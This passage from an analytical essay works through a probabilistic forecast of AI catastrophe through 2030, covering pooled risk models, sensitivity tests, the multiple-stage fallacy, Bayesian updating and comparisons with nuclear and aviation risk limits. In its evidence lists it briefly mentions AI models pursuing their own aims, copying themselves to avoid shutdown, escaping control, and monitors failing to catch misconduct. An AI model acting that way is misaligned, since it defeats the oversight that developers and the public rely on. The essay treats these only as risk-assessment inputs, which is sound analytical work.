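The geometric mean of 0.11% and 0.058% is about 0.08%, or 800 chances in a million. An ordinary average would give almost the same answer, because the two results are less than a factor of two apart. The 0.08% matches the panel's median for slow progress only by coincidence, since the panel's figure covers every developer.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, recommends using several imperfect risk models instead of one. A risk model is a description of how harm comes about, with a probability for each part. The paper argues that agreement between models with different assumptions should increase confidence. The agreement here deserves little confidence, though, because the forecaster knew the survey figures when she chose 0.5%. If she had chosen 0.1%, the second method would have given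 0.018%, a sixth of the first method's result.

### Which inputs matter

The next table shows how the pooled 0.08% changes when she divides or multiplies one input by three and leaves the others alone. When she changes the chance of rapid progress, she keeps the ratio between the chances of slow and moderate progress the same.

| Input | Original value | Result with a third of it | Result with three times it |
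|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's causal share | 30% | 0.046% | 0.138% |
| Risk if her reasoning is wrong | 0.5% | 0.052% | 0.131% |
| Chance that her reasoning is wrong | 10% | 0.053% | 0.131% |
| Panel's estimate for rapid progress | 1% | 0.063% | 0.115% |
| Chance of rapid progress | 20% | 0.067% | 0.109% |
| Any one misalignment step | 5% to 30% | 0.077% | 0.088% |
| Panel's estimate for slow progress | 0.08% | 0.078% | 0.085% |
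| Any one misuse step | 2% to 30% | 0.079% | 0.081% |

Jackson and colleagues suggest this kind of test as a partial check on risk models that nobody can compare with real catastrophes. If a large change in an input hardly changes the result, an error in that input matters less, so the forecaster does not need to spend a week deciding whether a misuse step should get 5% or 15%. Her time is better spent on the causal share, or on how high the risk could be if her model of it is wrong.

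The test changes only one input at a time, so it misses errors that affect several inputs together. Someone who is too optimistic about one misalignment step is probably too optimistic about the others. If the probabilities of all four steps should be three times as high, the probability of the whole misalignment chain rises 81-fold, from 0.0075% to about 0.61%, and the pooled forecast rises to about 0.26%.

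### A sceptic and a pessimist fill in the same table

A hypothetical sceptic and pessimist below use the same method with their own inputs. For slow progress, the sceptic uses the median superforecaster's figure from the 2022 tournament, as Hadshar reported it, and the pessimist uses the median domain expert's. Their other inputs are invented.

| Input | Sceptic | Worked forecast | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
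| Industry risk if progress is slow | 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.35% |
| Industry risk if progress is moderate | 0.03% | 0.28% | 1.3% |
| Industry risk if progress is rapid | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| Chance of slow, moderate, rapid progress | 50%, 45%, 5% | 30%, 50%, 20% | 10%, 40%, 50% |
| Developer's causal share | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Result of the first method | 0.0047% | 0.11% | 1.2% |
| Four misalignment steps | 10%, 1%, 5%, 1% | 30%, 5%, 10%, 5% | 70%, 30%, 40%, 30% |
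| Four misuse steps | 10%, 2%, 2%, 0.5% | 30%, 5%, 5%, 2% | 50%, 15%, 10%, 5% |
| Sum of the two chains | 0.00007% | 0.009% | 2.6% |
| Chance that the reasoning is wrong | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| Risk if it is wrong | 0.05% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Result of the second method | 0.0026% | 0.058% | 2.1% |
| Pooled forecast | 0.0035% | 0.08% | 1.6% |

The pessimist's answer is about 460 times the sceptic's, although few of their individual inputs seem absurd. Real people disagree almost as widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned and sceptical groups' final estimates differed by a factor of about 170.

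Once the sceptic and the pessimist have filled in the table, they can see which inputs are worth arguing about. Nearly all of the sceptic's second result depends on the 5% chance he gives of his reasoning being wrong and the 0.05% risk he assigns if it is. If he changed only those two inputs, to the worked forecast's 10% and 0.5%, his pooled forecast would more than quadruple, to 0.015%. The pessimist's weakest input is the last misalignment step, where she gives a model that has got out of control a 30% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2030. If she accepted 5% there, her forecast would fall from 1.6% to about 0.9%, but neither this change nor the sceptic's would bring them close to agreement.

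### Errors that come from splitting a question into steps

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts that he listed six stages Trump would have to get through and gave him at most a 50% chance at each. By late March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 75%.

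*The multiple stage fallacy* traces the error to using absolute probabilities instead of conditional ones. If Trump had already won four stages, he was a stronger candidate than Silver had believed, so he was also more likely to win the fifth. Even people who know this tend to raise the later probabilities too little when they only imagine the earlier stages being won.

The same applies to AI. Jackson and colleagues found that most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, and that this is rarely justified. A model that is good at writing malicious software, for example, is probably also good at avoiding detection. To use invented numbers, suppose three steps each have a 10% chance on average. If they are independent, the chance of all three is 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the developer's oversight is thoroughly broken, and each step has a 55% chance when it is and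 a 5% chance when it isn't, the average for each step is still 10% but the chance of all three is 1.7%, 17 times as high.

Estimating every dependence separately is impractical, because eight steps make 28 pairs. It is easier to do the calculation twice, once for a world with sound oversight and once for a world without it, and average the results.

A second error is to leave out pathways. The forecaster's two chains omit a cyberattack that starts a nuclear war, a leader who attacks because of a model's bad advice, and anything that nobody has thought of. Jackson and colleagues' participants suggested that, for this reason, many current methods in effect give only a lower bound on the risk. In his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the analyst Joe Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six steps to get about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. He thought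 he might add a percentage point or two for scenarios that did not fit his steps. A year later he had raised his estimate to more than 10%, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, thinks nobody should use this style of reasoning, because splitting a claim into enough steps can make anything look improbable. Carlsmith replies that leaving a claim unsplit can hide the fact that several things must all be true. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland raises a different objection. He thinks people become too optimistic when they ask how a catastrophe could happen instead of what it would take to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

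Lifland's point is weaker over four years than over fifty, because avoiding catastrophe through 2030 doesn't require reaching lasting safety by then. Carlsmith's reply is persuasive as long as the forecaster doesn't rely on the chain alone. Splitting a question can also push the answer up, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out. Someone who lists 20 separate routes to catastrophe and gives each 0.05%, because a smaller number feels arrogant, gets a total of 1%.

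A third error, which is harder to notice, is multiplying medians instead of means. If several uncertain steps are independent, the expected value of their product is the product of their means. Suppose a forecaster thinks each of four steps is equally likely to have a true probability of 0.5%, 5% or 50%. The median for each step is 5%, but the mean is 18.5%. Multiplying the medians gives about 0.0006%, while multiplying the means gives 0.12%, nearly 190 times as much. She should therefore enter her mean for each step, even though the median feels more like a best guess. The choice between median and mean also matters for the survey figures. If the panel's median for rapid progress were still 1% but its mean were 4%, using the mean would make the first method give 0.29% instead of 0.11%.

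Finally, some people refuse to give any answer below 1%, because a smaller number sounds overconfident. For this developer, 1% would be more than 12 times the worked forecast. With a causal share of 30%, it would also imply an industry-wide risk of 3.3%, over three times what the median expert expects even if progress is rapid. When a forecast multiplies a chain of steps, the same reluctance makes the result too low, because a forecaster who thinks 90% is immodest will give too little to each step. The markets' 75% for Trump, for example, required something like 80% for one remaining stage and 90% for the other.

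### Revising the forecast

New evidence changes the odds of a catastrophe by a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times likelier the evidence is in futures that contain the catastrophe than in futures that don't. If something happens that is three times likelier when the risk is real in this sense, 0.08% becomes

0.0008 × 3 / (0.0008 × 3 + 0.9992) ≈ 0.24%

Most evidence bears on the catastrophe less directly. Suppose investigators discover that a developer's monitors miss a whole class of misconduct, and the forecaster thinks this discovery is three times as likely if her reasoning about the steps is badly wrong as it is otherwise. That raises the chance that she is badly wrong from 10% to 25%, but the pooled forecast rises from 0.08% to only 0.12%. Before she triples any odds, she needs to be clear whether the evidence supports the claim that a catastrophe will happen or the claim that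 her reasoning is badly wrong.

If a sign would raise the forecast, its absence must lower the forecast, though usually by less. If she thinks a sign has a 10% chance of appearing within a year and would raise her forecast from 0.08% to 0.24%, then a year without it should lower her forecast to about 0.062%. A 2027 without a catastrophe would also lower the forecast, from 0.08% to 0.06% if the hazard rate is constant, but only to 0.078% if it triples every year.

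Several observable events should raise the figure:

- Investigators find that a model pursued an aim of its own during ordinary work, when nobody had told it to hack anything. This would raise the first two misalignment steps.
- METR or a similar body concludes that a model can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off, the finding that would raise the 2023 sceptics' estimate tenfold.
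- A new laboratory trial finds that current models make novices several times as likely to succeed. This would be a reason to raise the misuse steps, though by less than the increase in laboratory success.
- Somebody steals a leading model's weights.
- A developer hands most of its research to AI, with people checking only a small part of it. This would raise the chance of rapid progress and probably the misalignment steps too.

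Others should lower it:

- For a year, new models improve no faster than they did before late 2025.
- Outsiders secretly insert deliberately misaligned models into a developer's internal work, and its monitors catch nearly all of them. This is better evidence than a clean record, because the monitors had a real opportunity to fail.
- Outside investigators choose which internal transcripts to read, and find no serious misconduct over a long period.
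- Governments require DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders, and check that they do.

A disaster that killed a few thousand people could raise or lower the forecast. It would show that this kind of harm can happen, but it could also lead governments to impose protections. The forecaster should raise her estimate immediately and lower it again only if effective rules follow.

Counts of reported incidents are a poor guide. Jackson and colleagues' participants warned that developers may publicise successes and leave out failures, and that the usual databases of software flaws rarely record whether AI played a part. Reported incidents could therefore double because models are behaving worse or because companies have started looking harder for problems, and they could fall because companies have stopped looking.

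Forecasters can also easily count one event several times. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research all published accounts of the Hugging Face attack, and Axios and CyberScoop reported on it. If the attack's likelihood ratio is three, the forecast rises to 0.24%. Applying that ratio to each of the five accounts would multiply the odds by 243 and raise the forecast to 16%. The later accounts add evidence only where they report something new, such as METR's finding about the agents' message board. Counting both Anthropic's break-ins and the higher risk rating they led to would be the same mistake.

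The forecaster must also check which evidence each method already includes. The Hugging Face attack influenced her estimate for the first misalignment step, so she should not use it to raise the second method's result again. The panel's survey closed a month before the attack, so the first method's result does not reflect it and could reasonably go up a little. If she raised that result by half, the pooled forecast would go from 0.08% to just under 0.1%.

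### Expected deaths and tolerable risk

A 0.08% chance of 820 million deaths amounts to about 650,000 expected deaths, or 160,000 a year from 2027 to 2030. The total would be about 28,000 with the sceptic's figure and about 13 million with the pessimist's. If 60% of the risk would remain without this developer, the developer adds only about 260,000 of the 650,000 expected deaths.

The AI industry has no standard of its own to compare this with. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, whereas older industries set limits on the probability of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects many of those limits. Under American aviation rules, for example, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing its flight and landing safely should have a probability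 of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

Some limits concern the risk to one person. In the British nuclear industry, a member of the public's risk of death is unacceptable above 100 in a million per year of a plant's operation, and broadly acceptable below one in a million. In the worked forecast, a person's risk of dying in the catastrophe is at least a tenth of 0.08% over four years, or about 20 in a million per year, which falls between the two limits. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, calls this band "tolerable if ALARP", meaning that the operator must show it has made the risk as low as reasonably practicable. Above the band, the operator must reduce the risk almost regardless of cost.

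The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a stricter goal for nuclear plants. For an average person living nearby, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. A risk of 20 in a million would meet that goal only if other accidents killed 2% of the population every year.

Limits on individual risk do not distinguish between many people dying separately and all of them dying at once, so regulators also set limits for single events that kill many people. The worked forecast implies a yearly chance of about one in 5,000, which far exceeds those limits. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators' limits for an accident that kills 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year. The forecast is about 200 times the loosest of these, for an event that would kill 820,000 times as many people.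 It is also about twice the US limit for damage to a reactor's core, which *Upper bounds on tolerable uncertainty and risk* lists as one in 10,000 a year, and most core damage would kill few people or none.

A risk limit for one developer should also be stricter than one for the whole industry. American rules for rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards, and now allow 100 in a million for all three together. By the same logic, five frontier developers would have to share the total risk society would accept from them.

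These comparisons have limits. An OECD.AI article, also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, introduces the nuclear and aviation figures under the heading "Beware the analogy". Engineers have records of how often pumps and engines fail, and nothing in the worked forecast rests on comparable evidence. But weak evidence is a poor reason to loosen the standard. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, from MIRI, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, argues that other industries usually adopt stricter standards when more is at stake, and that they assume they have missed something important and leave a margin for it.

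### The objection to acting on the product

Anyone can produce a large number of expected deaths by multiplying a small probability by an enormous death toll. Suppose somebody claims that a harmless-looking experiment has a one in 10 million chance of killing all 8.2 billion people. That is 820 expected deaths, so a government that compared only expected deaths would pay to stop the experiment before it funded a clinic certain to save 800 lives. Someone else could then demand even more money by inventing a bigger disaster.

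The objection is strongest when nobody can say why the probability is one in 10 million rather than one in 10 billion. A chance of one in 1,250 is much larger than either, and regulators routinely act on smaller chances. But most of the second method's result comes from a guess about what would be true if the forecaster were wrong, so the objection partly applies to the 650,000 figure too.

The product also leaves out the benefits of AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid, a difference of about 1.1 million lives a year. (Many of the forecasters doubted that treatments discovered by AI would make much difference soon, because poverty and weak health systems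 are what keep those deaths high.)

Suppose the developer pauses for a year, halving its risk of catastrophe but giving up its 30% share of one such year's gain. These assumptions are invented, and they are generous to both the case for pausing and the case against it. The pause would save about 330,000 lives in expectation and lose about as many. A small change to any input would reverse the answer. The calculation also leaves out everyone who might be born later and the survivors' quality of life.

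Such numbers are more useful for comparing precautions. Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models can give very different estimates of the expected damage and still show that the same precaution would reduce it most. For example, the sceptic and the pessimist could both conclude that better monitoring inside the company would reduce the damage more than another filter on its public service.

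Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk estimates inform a decision without settling it, at least until the estimates become more reliable. A company could commit in advance to send any estimate above a set limit to its board, or to have outsiders run further tests. They warn that such a limit gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. One remedy they describe is to have a different person estimate each step, which makes it harder for anyone to adjust an answer until the product of all the estimates falls below the limit.
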